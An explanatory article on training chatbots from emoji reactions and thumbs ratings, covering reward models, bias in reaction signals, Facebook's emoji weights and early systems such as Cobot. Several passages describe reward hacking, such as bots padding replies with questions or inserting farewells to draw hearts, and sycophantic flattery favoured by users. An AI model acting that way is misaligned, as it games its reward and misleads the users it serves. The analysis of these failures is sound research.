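# Emoji Reactions and Thumbs Ratings as Training Feedback for Language-Model Agents

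## Reactions, rewards and preference labels

A reaction is an emoji or thumbs rating that a user attaches to a single message in a chat, usually a heart, thumbs-up or thumbs-down. Developers can use reactions to a chatbot's messages as training feedback, changing the model so that it writes more messages like those that received hearts and fewer like those that received a thumbs-down. Developers have tried this with small research chatbots and with mass-market products such as Meta AI and ChatGPT.

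A language model is a program that assigns probabilities to the possible continuations of a text and generates text by sampling from them. A language-model agent is a language model embedded in software that acts on its output, for instance by sending a message, searching the web or running code. A chatbot is the simplest example, since it does almost nothing except send messages. Researchers call the model inside an agent the policy, meaning a rule for choosing a response to a prompt. The prompt includes the earlier turns of the conversation, because the response depends on all of them.

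### From a tap to a changed model

Suppose a user asks Meta AI for help with a birthday message to a sister, likes the draft, then presses and holds on it and picks the heart. *Reinforcement Learning from User Feedback* (Han, Chen and colleagues, 2025) describes how Meta used such reactions.

To turn a heart reaction into a label, engineers first take the message, the prompt that led to it and up to ten turns of conversation, and label them together as 1. Messages without a heart get a 0. This is a very coarse form of scalar feedback, which scores one response on its own. The label doesn't record why the user tapped the heart. The user may have liked the wording, been in a good mood, or wanted a friendly way to end the chat.

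The labels then train a reward model, a second model that predicts a score for any response, including responses no user has ever read. Meta's team took a small language model, Llama 3 8B, and replaced the layer that outputs words with one that outputs P(reaction given context and response), the estimated probability p that this message in this conversation gets a heart. Training reduces the cross-entropy loss:

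loss = −[label × log p + (1 − label) × log(1 − p)]

A predicted 2% chance of a heart gives a loss of 3.9 if a heart arrives and 0.02 if none does. Over many messages of the same kind, total loss is lowest when the prediction equals the share that received a heart.

That share is about one message in a thousand on Meta AI, so the team over-represented messages with hearts, which made up 100,000 of the million training examples. This inflates the predicted probabilities. But as long as engineers pick examples by label alone, it adds the same amount (about 4.7) to the log-odds of every message, the logarithm of p/(1 − p), so the ranking of messages doesn't change.

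Finally, the score is used as the reward, the number that training is meant to increase. The policy generates four responses to a real user's prompt, the reward model scores them, and an update makes the highest-scoring one more probable. After thousands of rounds, the policy writes in whatever style gets high scores, even on prompts that have nothing to do with birthdays.

Left alone, this process drifts. The reward model learned from messages of the kind the old policy wrote, and its scores mean little for text of a very different sort. Developers therefore subtract a penalty for moving away from the starting model:

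objective = average reward − β × KL(new policy, starting model)

KL stands for the Kullback-Leibler divergence. It is computed by sampling responses from the new policy, dividing each response's probability by its probability under the starting model, and averaging the logarithms of these ratios. A response that is now ten times as likely contributes 2.3 to the average. The constant β sets how heavily the divergence is penalized. Rafailov, Sharma and colleagues (2023), in *Direct Preference Optimization*, gave two reasons for the penalty: it keeps the policy where the reward model is accurate, and it stops the policy from collapsing onto a few high-scoring answers. The penalty does not correct a reward that was wrong to begin with.

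Developers test whether users react more to the changed model by running an A/B test, which randomly assigns users to two or more versions of a product and compares their behaviour. Meta compared the reaction rate, the share of a model's messages that receive a given reaction. Such a test is good evidence on whether hearts went up, but if hearts are the only outcome measured, it doesn't show whether the answers got better.

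### Annotators and pairwise preferences

Training on emoji reactions and thumbs ratings is a variant of reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF). *CleanRM* (Pan, Yang and colleagues, 2026) describes RLHF as the predominant way of aligning language models with human preferences, used for GPT-6 and Claude 5 among others. The tutorial *Aligning Large Language Models with Human Feedback* (Zeng, Viano and colleagues, 2026) lays out the standard pipeline. A developer first trains the model to imitate good answers, typically written by experts. Annotators, who are paid to judge responses under written guidelines, then see a prompt with two responses and choose the better one. In the tutorial's example, a student asks how to answer a professor's email about a late assignment. One response drafts a polite apology with a new deadline, while the other advises the student to claim to be busy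 and let the professor deal with it.

Such a choice is a pairwise preference. The Bradley-Terry model, a formula from 1952 that statisticians also use to rank sports teams, turns many of them into scores:

P(A preferred to B) = sigmoid(r(A) − r(B)), where sigmoid(z) = 1/(1 + e^(−z))

Here r is the reward model's score. Equal scores mean a 50% chance that an annotator picks A, a lead of 1 means 73%, and a lead of 2 means 88%. Training minimises −log sigmoid(r(chosen) − r(rejected)) over all the pairs. This raises the chosen response's score and lowers the rejected one's, with the largest adjustments for pairs the reward model had in the wrong order.

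Sun, Shen and Ton (2024), in *Rethinking Bradley-Terry Models in Preference-Based Reward Modeling*, set out the assumptions behind the formula. Each response is assumed to have a fixed true value for its prompt. Each annotator is assumed to add a personal bias to that value and pick the response with the higher sum, and the difference between two such biases is assumed to follow the same logistic distribution for every prompt and response. Real groups of annotators can violate these assumptions. Zeng and colleagues give an example of three hypothetical people who each rank three answers consistently, but whose majority prefers the first to the second, the second to the third and the third to the first, so no set of scores can reproduce the majority's preferences.

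The Bradley-Terry formula uses only the difference between two responses' scores, so adding 10 to both scores changes nothing. *Calibrated Decision Rewards* (Agnihotri and Kapoor, 2026) therefore calls these scores "only meaningful within one prompt". It reports that Bradley-Terry reward models are still the default, but that some labs have moved to language models that judge answers against a rubric, and that DeepSeek-V4 replaced scalar reward models with one of these.

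A reaction classifier compares a response with the whole pool of messages and estimates the probability that a user will react to it. Unlike Bradley-Terry scores, these probabilities can be compared across prompts, but they measure the chance of a reaction rather than the quality of the response.

Han and colleagues tested whether a classifier trained on isolated labels can still rank two answers to the same prompt. They used Anthropic's public helpfulness data, in which people had chosen between two responses. They discarded one response from each pair at random and labelled the other 1 if it had won and 0 if it had lost. The classifier trained on these labels lost only 3% in accuracy compared with a Bradley-Terry model trained on the full pairs. Because responses were discarded at random, every prompt was as likely to end up with a 1 as with a 0. Heart reactions in a real product are less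 evenly distributed, so the experiment measures the accuracy lost by removing the pairs, but not the accuracy lost when some conversations attract more hearts than others.

Developers still want reactions because they are free and come from people who had a use for the answer. Annotators cost money and work under guidelines written by researchers. Han and colleagues object that these guidelines may not reflect the priorities of everyday users. Pairwise choices are much harder to get from users than reactions are. Pan and colleagues note that users would have to stop and compare several responses, whereas likes accumulate in ordinary use. If one message in a thousand receives a heart, a product that sends 100 million messages a day collects 100,000 hearts a day, as many as Meta's whole training set contained.

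### Random error, sparsity and bias

Critics usually call reactions noisy without distinguishing between random error, sparsity and systematic bias. A developer with a popular product can always collect more data, so it matters which of these problems more data would fix.

Random error is the slipped thumb, or the heart meant for the message above. It strikes good and bad responses alike. Pan and colleagues give the algebra for labels that should be positive or negative. Let μ be the probability that a response the user liked ends up with a negative label, and ν the probability that a disliked response ends up with a positive one. Then:

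P(positive label) = (1 − μ − ν) × P(user liked it) + ν

If the error rates μ and ν are the same for every response and sum to less than 1, the better-liked response still has the higher chance of a positive label. The errors shrink the difference between responses, but a larger sample makes it detectable again.

Feedback is sparse when nearly all responses receive none. If users leave one heart per thousand messages, 10,000 messages produce about 10 hearts, give or take 3, which is too few for a developer to distinguish a model with a reaction rate of 0.10% from one with 0.12%. A million messages produce about 1,000 hearts, give or take 32, which is easily enough. More traffic therefore solves the problem, but slowly, since halving the relative error takes four times as many messages. A company with millions of users has enough traffic for this, but a personal agent that learns from one user's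 taps never will.

Systematic bias is error that depends on what the message is or where it appears. *Unbiased Reward Modeling from Implicit Feedback for LLM Alignment* (Wang, Yang and colleagues, 2026) models a like, a copy or a share as a product, Y = Y* × T. Y* is 1 if the user liked the response, T is 1 if the user acts, and the developer observes only Y. A zero may therefore come from a user who disliked the response or from one who liked it but didn't act. The reaction propensity, which is the probability that a user who likes a response reacts to it, varies with the conversation. In the paper's example, people copy a good factual answer into their notes but rarely copy small talk, even if they enjoyed it. Hearts on Meta AI, by contrast, clustered in emotional bonding with the chatbot, recommendations and personal writing.

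In the algebra above, μ now changes from message to message, so a response that fewer users like can collect more positive labels. More traffic does not correct this, because a hundred times as much data makes the estimate ten times as precise but leaves the ranking wrong. As Pan and colleagues point out, a developer cannot in general work out μ and ν from the faulty labels alone, so corrections need some clean labels or extra assumptions.

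### A worked example: tax advice and companionship

In a hypothetical example, users ask about their taxes in one kind of conversation and chat for company in another. The log-odds of a heart reaction are the quality of the answer plus an effect of the kind of conversation. Because hearts are rare, adding a constant to the log-odds is almost the same as multiplying the reaction rate, so the conversation effect represents reaction propensity.

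| Response | Conversation effect | Answer quality | Log-odds of a heart | Reaction rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Good tax answer | −8.1 | +0.5 | −7.6 | 0.05% |
| Poor tax answer | −8.1 | −0.5 | −8.6 | 0.02% |
| Good companionship reply | −5.0 | +0.5 | −4.5 | 1.1% |
| Poor companionship reply | −5.0 | −0.5 | −5.5 | 0.4% |

The poor companionship reply gets eight times as many hearts as the good tax answer. If a developer trained the model to imitate only the messages with the highest reaction rates, the training data would include poor companionship replies and leave out good tax answers.

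If an annotator compares the two tax answers side by side and chooses according to the same scores, the difference in the Bradley-Terry formula is (−8.1 + 0.5) − (−8.1 − 0.5) = 1. The −8.1 cancels, and the annotator picks the good answer 73% of the time. For the two companionship replies, the −5.0 cancels and the result is again 73%. A pairwise choice between answers to the same prompt cancels any term that depends only on the prompt, however large it is.

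Sun and colleagues argue that comparing responses to different prompts can work even better than comparing responses to the same prompt, because their value tends to differ more and people make fewer mistakes when the gap is wide. This argument assumes that errors don't depend on the prompt, which might be nearly true for an annotator who follows guidelines. With heart reactions, the wide gap between a tax answer and a companionship reply comes mostly from the type of conversation, and the worse response is ranked higher.

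Policy training also compares answers to one prompt, which limits the damage. Rafailov and colleagues proved that if two reward functions differ only by a term that depends on the prompt, they imply the same pairwise preferences and the same optimal policy. Under the drift penalty, the best policy gives each response a probability proportional to its starting probability times exp(reward/β). A bonus for the prompt multiplies this value by the same factor for every response, so the factor cancels when the probabilities are scaled to sum to 1. Common training algorithms reach a similar result by subtraction. RLOO subtracts the average reward of the other responses to the same prompt from each response's reward. GRPO subtracts the group's average reward and divides by the spread of the group's rewards. Meta's procedure of picking the best of four responses uses only the order of the rewards.

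So a reward model that had learned the table perfectly would do the policy little harm, even though its scores for tax and companionship are so far apart. It could still do some harm if the classifier outputs the probability of a heart instead of the log-odds. The gap between good and poor responses would then be 0.7 percentage points for companionship and 0.03 for tax, so an algorithm that uses the raw size of the gap would learn mostly from the companionship chats.

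### When the conversation effect passes for style

A reward model receives only text and a label, not the two separate columns of the table. Suppose companionship replies are warm and full of exclamation marks while tax answers are dry. Warm wording then predicts hearts across the pooled data, and a classifier can lower its loss by crediting the wording instead of the topic. The conversation effect then becomes part of the response's score, so comparing answers to the same prompt no longer removes it. In the example, the two conversation effects differ by 3.1. If the classifier credits a third of that difference to warm wording, a poor but warm tax answer gains 1.03 for tone, loses 1 for quality, and scores higher than the good but dry one.

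*Aligning Language Models Towards Counterfactual Invariance* (2026) tested a general-purpose reward model by keeping each response fixed, changing only the race or gender in the prompt, and scoring the response again. Scores were systematically higher under the white and male prompts. A shift that raises every answer to a prompt equally would be harmless in GRPO because it cancels out. But the test also found a harmful effect: each response scored higher under the prompt the policy had written it for, by about 0.09 for race and 0.15 for gender on the reward model's own scale. The reward model therefore rewarded answers tailored to the user's demographic group, and GRPO passes that incentive on to the policy.

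Ordinary accuracy tests can overstate how well a model chooses among answers to the same prompt. *When LLM Judge Scores Look Good but Best-of-N Decisions Fail* (Landesberg, 2026) compared GPT-5's scores for answers to 5,000 prompts with reference ratings. The correlation was 0.47 over all answers but only 0.27 among answers to the same prompt, because 74% of the variation in GPT-5's scores, and 81% in the reference ratings, lay between prompts. Picking the top-scored of four answers achieved 21% of the possible improvement over picking at random. GPT-5 was judging answers rather than predicting reactions, but the same problem applies to predicting reactions. A classifier that only recognised companionship chats would do well on a pooled test of which answers get hearts, but it wouldn't help choose among four answers to a tax question.

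Comparing two responses to the same prompt cancels effects of the prompt but not effects of the responses. Developers usually train reward models on such pairwise choices, and *Debiasing Reward Models via Causally Motivated Inference-Time Intervention* (2026) lists length and exclamation marks among the features that can raise a reward model's score whether or not the answer helps. *BiasReducer* (2026) adds hedging and sycophancy to the list. Sycophancy means agreeing with or flattering users at the expense of accuracy or their interests. If users prefer a flattering answer to an honest one, both their heart reactions and their pairwise choices will favour it.

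A policy trained on scores with such faults is likely to exploit them. Researchers call this reward hacking, which means raising the measured reward in a way that does not serve its purpose. For example, a chatbot might say goodbye in the middle of a conversation because farewells tend to draw hearts. A developer can write guidelines that tell annotators to mark down flattery and needless farewells, but users who tap a heart have no such guidelines.

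## What an emoji reaction expresses

Without guidelines, users decide for themselves what a heart or a thumbs-up means. Most research on this comes from social networks and messaging apps, where people react to each other's posts.

### Emotion and approval

Researchers have often used emoji reactions as ready-made labels for emotion. For example, a post with crying-face reactions can be used to train a program to recognise sadness. Tardelli, Alvisi and colleagues tested whether this is justified in *Emoji Reactions on Telegram* (2025). They collected 647,879 messages about cryptocurrencies, each with at least one reaction, posted during 2024 in 993 public chats on the messaging app Telegram.

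A classifier labelled each message as positive, neutral or negative. To label the reactions, the researchers used a published list to score each emoji −1, 0 or +1, then averaged the scores under each message. An average of 0.2 or more counted as positive, and −0.2 or less as negative. For example, six hearts and four negative emoji average (6 − 4)/10 = 0.2, which counts as positive.

Over 84% of the negative and neutral messages received positive reactions, and fewer than 0.3% of the negative messages received negative ones. The cut-offs are symmetrical, so they can't explain this imbalance.

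Tardelli and colleagues then had GPT-4o assign an emotion to each emoji, and removed one emotion at a time to see whether the remaining reactions matched the message's emotion more closely. Removing joy brought the reactions closer in 6% of messages, compared with 1.3% for sadness. The joy group was broad and included gratitude, agreement and love. They suggest that people often use these emoji to support the message's author, and that a heart under a sad post means something like "I'm here for you".

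Part of the positivity may come from Telegram itself. Channel administrators can limit reactions to a small, often mostly positive set, so some readers can't react with disapproval. Cryptocurrency channels may also have unusually cheerful customs. Nobody had checked the classifiers against human labels for these messages.

The mismatch is less damaging than it looks for training a chatbot, because the developer wants to know whether the user liked the reply, not whether the user shared its mood. A heart under a sad message can be a good sign of approval, but it is hard to tell what the user approved of. If a chatbot answers a grieving user with kind condolences and wrong advice about inheritance tax, a heart meant for the condolences also rewards the tax advice.

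Reactions vary with content. *AraCrypto-ML* (2026) compared the reactions to 1,857 Arabic Facebook posts about cryptocurrencies. Love made up 71% of the reactions to the average educational post but only 33% for sceptical warnings, where "haha" reached 39%. But promotional posts got 68% love, so using love as a measure of quality would reward advertising almost as much as education. "Haha" is even harder to score because a reader may be laughing at the scam or at the person warning about it. *AraCrypto-ML* avoids interpreting it as irony.

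Whether an emoji seems positive or negative can depend on who is reading it. *People's Views on Smiley Emoji on WeChat Platform, Positive Emotion and Sarcasm* (2026) asked 29 people which emoji they could safely use on WeChat, the Chinese messaging app. Thirteen advised against the plain smile unless the sender was very sure of the intention, tying it with "bye" for the most warnings. Twenty-seven thought the facepalm was safe in most cases. The sample is tiny and comes from one platform, and the study concerns emoji inside messages rather than reactions to them. Still, it casts doubt on a rule like "smile = +1" for an app with users in many countries.

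### Thumbs-up as acknowledgement

In a workplace chat, a manager writes that the three o'clock meeting has moved to four, and six colleagues tap the thumbs-up. They are letting the manager know that they have read the message, not rating it.

The same habit could mislead a developer whose agent reports on its work. If the agent writes "The payment failed because the card has expired" and the user taps the thumbs-up, the user probably means "noted". Some agents also use reactions this way. OpenClaw is software that connects an AI agent to chat apps, and its documentation page *Reactions* lists four levels for how often the agent reacts to messages. One level is "ack", the usual abbreviation for acknowledgement.

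A similar convention appeared among AI agents in a training experiment. In *Avalon-M1*, Zarov, Course and colleagues (2026) trained a language model to work as a small organisation. One copy of the model acts as chief executive and can hire up to eight others as specialists. They share files and a message board like the workplace chat app Slack, where they can react to each other's posts. The reward depends on how well the whole organisation does its task, so no agent is rewarded directly for giving or receiving a thumbs-up.

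Use of the thumbs-up rose from about 0.5 per run at the start of training to about 8 by the end. Zarov and colleagues describe much of this as acknowledgement, a way to tell another agent that a message has been read. Their table of emoji uses gives the thumbs-up the entry "Acknowledgement (97% of reactions)", which most naturally means that 97% of all reactions were thumbs-ups, not that 97% of thumbs-ups were acknowledgements.

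These reactions show that a reaction can become common and useful to a group without being a rating. They all came from AI agents, so they are not evidence of how often an office worker's thumbs-up means "read".

The number of reactions also grew with team size, roughly as the number of specialists to the power 2.62, while the amount of text on the board grew with an exponent of 1.55. A team with twice as many specialists therefore had about six times as many reactions but only about three times as much text. That is about twice as many reactions for the same amount of text, and there is no reason to think the text was twice as good.

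Other emoji acquired narrower uses, such as marking finished work, jokes or alarms. One marked bad news, such as a post reporting that "all 10 markets lost money". If a developer scored that emoji as negative feedback, training would penalize an agent for honestly reporting a loss.

### Buttons placed in advance

The app's design also affects the count. Wu, Hyk and colleagues (2024), in *Designing an Evaluation Framework for Large Language Models in Astronomy Research*, built a Slack chatbot that answers astronomers' questions from a collection of 300,000 papers. The bot puts one thumbs-up and one thumbs-down under each of its answers to guide users towards one or the other.

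When a bot adds a thumbs-up and a thumbs-down to its answer for users to click, Slack includes both in the displayed totals. If one user then clicks the thumbs-up, Slack shows two thumbs-ups and one thumbs-down. A program reading those totals would record 67% approval, although the only person who voted approved. An answer nobody has rated shows one of each and looks evenly disputed. Subtracting the bot's reactions corrects the totals but doesn't change how the buttons affect users. A thumbs-up beside a thumbs-down looks like a rating option, so users are probably less likely to click it just to show they have read the answer.

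Hyk, McCormick and colleagues (2025), in *From Queries to Criteria*, ran the bot for four weeks at the Space Telescope Science Institute. Users sent 368 queries and left 345 reactions, almost one per answer, whereas Meta AI received a heart on about one message in a thousand. The ready-made buttons don't fully explain this difference, because the astronomers had signed up for a study of the bot. The shared channel also helped, because it let people other than the asker vote on an answer, which they couldn't do in a private message. This happened in 101 cases, usually in addition to the asker's own reaction.

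These thumbs carried information about answer quality. Astronomers wrote their own answers to 40 of the questions, and a language model scored how close the bot's answers came to them. The scores correlated with the thumbs counts at 0.82. The thumbs also fit users' behaviour. When users rephrased a question whose first answer they had rated, the rating was a thumbs-down 73% of the time. Forty questions is a small sample, and these users were experts who often asked about things they already knew. But when there are two opposite buttons with a clear purpose, a thumb can summarise an answer's quality reasonably well.

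A thumbs rating only summarizes what a user thought of an answer, however. Hyk and colleagues found the ratings too coarse to show what users cared about, so they interviewed 11 astronomers. The interviewees wanted correct answers with relevant citations, honest expressions of doubt and enough detail to be useful. One said of an answer, "I'm pretty sure this answer is accurate, but doesn't really tell you anything". In a demonstration by Wu and colleagues, the example user gives a thumbs-up and then writes that the second citation seems irrelevant. A developer who trained on the thumbs-up alone would reward that citation along with the rest of the answer.

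Answers to questions from younger astronomers also got significantly better ratings. Younger users might be more generous, but recent graduates also asked different questions. They tried to trick the bot more often and asked more about what it could do. The thumbs ratings alone are not enough to tell which of these explains the difference.

### Facebook's weights for emoji

Facebook had to put a number on each emoji because its News Feed orders posts by a single score. In simplified form, the part of the score that comes from user actions is:

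score = sum over actions of (weight of the action × predicted probability that the user takes it)

In 2016 Facebook added five emoji to the like button: love, haha, wow, sad and angry. In a *Washington Post* investigation, *Five points for anger, one for a ‘like’*, Merrill and Oremus (2021) found from leaked internal documents that each emoji counted as much as five likes from 2017. Hagey and Horwitz (2021) reported the same five points in the *Wall Street Journal*, in *Facebook Tried to Make Its Platform a Healthier Place*. The points were part of a system called "meaningful social interactions", which gave a like one point and a significant comment 30. Metz, in *Likes, anger emojis and RSVPs*, dates the plan for that system to December 2017.

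Facebook's engineers reasoned that choosing an emoji took more effort than clicking "like", so the post must have made a stronger impression. Posts with many emoji reactions also tended to keep people engaged, and Facebook was worried because users were posting and commenting less. The company also tended to give new features high weights so that people would adopt them. None of this establishes that a person who taps the angry face wants to see more posts of that kind.

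Two hypothetical posts illustrate the effect of the weight. Post A has an 8% chance of a like. Post B has a 3% chance of a like and a 2% chance of an angry reaction. The weights below are the ones Merrill and Oremus reported.

| Period | Weight of "love" | Weight of "angry" | Score of post A | Score of post B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| From 2017 | 5 | 5 | 0.08 | 0.13 |
| From 2018 | 4 | 4 | 0.08 | 0.11 |
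| 2020, first cut | 1.5 | 1.5 | 0.08 | 0.06 |
| From September 2020 | 2 | 0 | 0.08 | 0.03 |

Post B comes first under the early weights and second under the later ones, although users' behaviour is the same throughout.

Mark Zuckerberg, Facebook's chief executive, once told a user that the angry face could be used to show dislike. Under Facebook's ranking formula, people who followed this advice got more of what they disliked. In 2019 the company's data scientists found that angry reactions were much more common on misinformation, toxic posts and low-quality news. Staff proposed giving each emoji its own weight, but Facebook held back from ranking one emotion above another. Keeping the weights equal was also a judgment, because it made an angry reaction as good a reason to promote a post as a loving one. Further research found that people disliked getting angry reactions on their own posts.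 Facebook cut the weight of all the emoji in 2020, and that September it set the weight of "angry" to zero.

After the cut, users saw less misinformation and less graphic violence, and their level of activity didn't change. These results are encouraging evidence for the cut, but they don't isolate its effect, because Facebook changed other weights at the same time and stopped counting single-character comments, which people had used to push posts up the feed.

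Techdirt's *Let Me Rewrite That For You* objected that the *Post* had focused too much on anger, when the higher weight applied to all five emoji. The totals support this objection. In 2020, users clicked "angry" 429 million times a week, "love" 11 billion times and "like" 63 billion times. At five points per emoji and one per like, that would be about 2 billion points for angry, 55 billion for love and 63 billion for likes. But even a small total can matter a great deal if it is concentrated on posts that shouldn't be promoted, and Facebook's own research found that angry reactions were concentrated on such posts.

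People who wrote for Facebook also adapted to the formula. Hagey and Horwitz describe an internal report in which one Polish party's social media team estimated that the new ranking had shifted its posts from half negative to 80% negative. Comments and reshares probably contributed more to this shift than emoji did, because they earned more points. Facebook could only choose among posts that other people had written, and those people took time to notice what worked. In contrast, when developers use emoji weights as the reward for a chatbot, as some did with early systems, training directly changes how the chatbot writes.

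### From emoji to number

Facebook chose its weights partly to influence behaviour. A developer who wants a reaction to measure whether a user liked a response can ask how much the tap should change the estimate. Bayes' rule, the standard formula for updating a probability on new evidence, gives an answer in log-odds:

value of an emoji = log [P(user taps it, if they liked the response) / P(user taps it, if they didn't)]

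A user who taps the thumbs-up to acknowledge responses might use it on 50% of those they like and 45% of those they don't. As evidence that this user liked a response, each thumbs-up has a value of log(50/45), or about 0.1. If another user taps it on 5% of the responses they like and 0.5% of the others, the value is log(5/0.5), or 2.3, about 22 times as large. A table with one number per emoji assumes that the ratio between the two rates is the same across users and kinds of conversation. If a group uses an emoji sarcastically, the ratio falls below 1 and the correct value is negative.

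A developer can't work out this ratio or the error rates μ and ν from the taps alone. They need a separate measure, such as interviews or the astronomers' own answers, for at least a sample. That measure must be about the response itself, not the news it contained or the user's gratitude for a kind tone.

Developers who turn reactions into numerical feedback also need to assign a value to the absence of a reaction. If an app has no thumbs-down, unhappy users can only leave the response alone, so no reaction is a worse sign there than in an app with both buttons. The available reactions also differ between apps, which matters for an agent that works across several. Apple's iMessage has six kinds of reaction, including "dislike" and "question", while the choice on Telegram depends on the chat. A developer who pools hearts from the two assumes that people choose a heart for the same reasons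 whatever other reactions are available.

Finally, the mapping assumes that the ratio stays the same during training. Suppose a chatbot learns to end every reply with "Tap the heart if this helped!", and users start giving hearts out of politeness, even when the reply didn't help. Hearts become more common after both good and bad replies, so the ratio moves towards 1. The ratio measured on the old model's messages then overstates how strongly a heart indicates a good reply from the new model.

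## Early chatbots trained on user reactions

Researchers trained chat programs on users' reactions long before messaging apps had emoji reactions. They published detailed results for three such projects between 2000 and 2023: a program in a text-based virtual world, a set of small research chatbots, and a large chatbot that Meta opened to the public.

### Cobot

Cobot was a program in LambdaMOO, a text-based virtual world that Pavel Curtis founded at the research centre Xerox PARC in 1990. LambdaMOO's users meet in rooms, where they talk and act by typing. If a user types "comfort buster", everyone in the room reads that the user comforts Buster. Cobot logged in like any other user and spent most of its time in the Living Room, which usually held 5 to 20 people. At first it acted only when someone addressed it, for example to report who talked to whom most often. In May 2000, Isbell, Shelton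 and colleagues made it act unprompted and learn from users which actions they liked (*A Social Reinforcement Learning Agent*, 2000).

Every few minutes, Cobot chose one of nine actions. Four brought up sports or politics, and two started a "roll call", a LambdaMOO game in which people sign up to a phrase such as "tired of Lewinsky". The other three were commenting on the mood of the room, introducing two users to each other, and staying silent.

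Users could respond with the commands "reward" and "punish", which gave Cobot a positive or negative number. They had already been hugging and spanking Cobot before it could learn, so the researchers also counted such verbs, at a lower weight. The program credited all feedback to its latest unprompted action. If a user hugged Cobot for answering a question, the hug counted in favour of the last roll call or remark Cobot had made on its own.

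Some users probably hugged Cobot to climb its list of "playmates", the users who interacted with it most, rather than to show approval. *Cobot in LambdaMOO* (Isbell, Kearns and colleagues, 2006) describes users competing for places on the list. One announced, "I've worked SO hard to beat HFh!" (HFh was Isbell's own character). A hug counted as an interaction, so it helped a user up the list, and it also trained Cobot.

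Cobot learned a separate policy for each user and combined the policies of whoever was in the room. The researchers had expected a few enthusiasts to give most of the feedback, and separate policies kept those users from deciding how Cobot behaved for everyone else. The design also made learning faster, which mattered because users who saw no effect from their rewards would soon stop giving them.

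Between May and October 2000, Cobot took 63,123 unprompted actions and received 3,171 rewards and punishments from 254 users. At most about one action in 20 got any feedback. Of the 254 users, 218 gave feedback 20 times or fewer. One user, whom the researchers call User M, gave it 594 times, nearly a fifth of the total.

For most users, Cobot learned almost nothing, and its policies for them stayed close to choosing all nine actions equally often. For User M, it learned to choose roll calls 99% of the time. User S gave feedback only 69 times but had consistent tastes, and for that user Cobot learned to choose comments on the room 38% of the time, compared with 11% by chance. When either of them was in the Living Room, Cobot's behaviour shifted towards that user's preferences. A few policies also depended on the situation. User O, for instance, disliked roll calls mainly when there had already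 been several.

Yet Cobot's average reward fell over the five months, which in most reinforcement learning would mean that the program was getting worse. Isbell and colleagues give two other explanations. Users of LambdaMOO valued novelty, so an action that amused them in May could annoy them by September. Users also stopped giving feedback once Cobot did what they wanted. Users M and S both gave less feedback overall as Cobot's behaviour came to match their tastes.

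The second explanation is plausible, but two users are little evidence, and people who had lost interest in training Cobot would also have stopped giving feedback. Either way, the same user's tendency to react changed over time, so a drop in hearts from one month to the next doesn't show that a chatbot has got worse.

### Predicting emoji from the user's next message

Cobot's users had to type a command to give feedback. In *Way Off-Policy Batch Deep Reinforcement Learning of Implicit Human Preferences in Dialog*, Jaques, Ghandeharioun and colleagues (2019) tried to infer from the user's next message whether the user had liked the bot's response. They put more than 40 small dialogue models on a website, most of them quite different from one another, and logged 14,232 pairs of user messages and bot responses.

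Suppose a bot wishes a user a great day and the user writes back, "oh thank you that's very sweet of you". The researchers ran the user's message through DeepMoji, a network that another team had trained on tweets to predict which emoji a tweet contained. For any text, DeepMoji gives a probability for each of 64 common emoji. Jaques and her colleagues then set a weight for each emoji by hand, after watching how well DeepMoji detected emotions in chats, and computed:

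sentiment score = sum over the 64 emoji of (weight × predicted probability)

In a made-up example, if DeepMoji gave 60% to a heart with weight 1, 30% to a smile with weight 0.5 and 10% to a crying face with weight −1, the score would be 0.6 + 0.15 − 0.1 = 0.65. This score would be part of the reward for the bot's response.

Users don't have to tap anything, so every response that gets a reply also gets a score. However, the score measures the user's mood, whatever its cause. If a user writes "my dog died this morning", the bot's previous response gets a low score, however good it was. A fixed table of weights also gives an emoji the same weight whatever the user means by it.

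The researchers added other cues to the sentiment score. They counted each "ha" in the user's message as laughter, and rewarded long messages, long conversations and responses similar in meaning to what the user had written. They also rewarded the bot for asking questions, because psychologists consider this part of good listening.

They had chosen these cues from the psychology of conversation, without checking them against what users said they liked. Jaques, Shen and colleagues (2020) made that check in *Human-centric dialog training via offline reinforcement learning*. Their website had buttons for voting each response up or down. They computed 30 possible cues for the logged responses and compared the averages across those with an upvote, a downvote and no vote.

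Only some of the cues followed the votes. Users laughed more and wrote more positive messages after responses they upvoted. The length of the conversation was no higher for upvoted responses, although it had made up 12% of the reward in 2019. The researchers dropped it and changed the rest of the mixture:

| Cue | Weight in 2019 | Weight in 2020 |
|---|---|---|
| Positive sentiment in the user's message | 0.14 | 0.10 |
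| Sentiment improving over the conversation | 0.14 | none |
| Laughter in the user's message | 0.15 | 0.10 |
| Number of words in the user's message | 0.15 | none |
| Length of the conversation | 0.12 | none |
| Similarity between the bot's response and the user's messages | 0.14 | 0.30 |
| Questions asked by the bot | 0.16 | 0.10 |
| Positive sentiment in the bot's response | none | 0.10 |
| Little repetition by the bot | none | 0.30 |

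Half of the 2020 reward depended only on the bot's own text, and a fifth depended on the user's sentiment and laughter. The researchers picked the weights after trying three sets and chatting with the resulting bots.

Any rule for turning emoji into numbers needs calibration, and checking cues against votes is one form of it. The check is limited here because the votes were rare and came from the same people as the messages. A user who is polite to chatbots may both upvote a dull response and thank the bot for it, so the two measures would agree even though neither is strong evidence of quality.

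### Learning offline from logged chats

A chatbot that learns live from strangers may learn to be abusive. The researchers therefore trained their bots offline, on a fixed log of past conversations, so that they could test each bot before anyone else talked to it. But the responses in the log came from other models and covered only a tiny part of what a new bot might say.

The bots learned by a method called Q-learning. It treats the choice of each word as an action and estimates Q, the total reward to expect after choosing that word. Training moves each estimate towards a target:

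target for Q = reward now + γ × highest Q among the possible next words

The researchers set the constant γ to 0.5, so a reward one step later counted half as much. The reward from the user came only after they had replied to the bot's full response, and the formula passed it back, word by word, to the choices that led to it.

The trouble comes from taking the highest Q. The bots had a vocabulary of 20,000 words, and most of them never appeared at a given point in the log, so the estimates for those words were little more than guesses. Suppose every word has a true value of 0 and each estimate has a random error with a standard deviation of 1. The highest of 20,000 such estimates will be about 4. A bot that learned live would try the overrated word, get no reward and lower the estimate, but an offline bot can't test the word, so the error remains and spreads to its estimates for earlier words.

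The researchers used two remedies. They computed each estimate of future reward five times, with different random parts of the network switched off each time, and used the lowest result. This lowers the estimate most where the network is least certain. They also kept the bot close to the original dialogue model with the same drift penalty as in RLHF, setting the equivalent of β = 2. A word that the original model would almost never use there is therefore heavily penalized, even if its estimated Q is high.

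Without the penalty, the bot in the 2019 experiment was a clear case of reward hacking. The question cue gave half a point for a question word and half a point for a question mark, so the bot asked a question in every response and filled each response up to the 30-word limit. One of its questions was "where did you say to me?" With the penalty, the bots wrote mostly sensible sentences and became more cheerful, polite and supportive.

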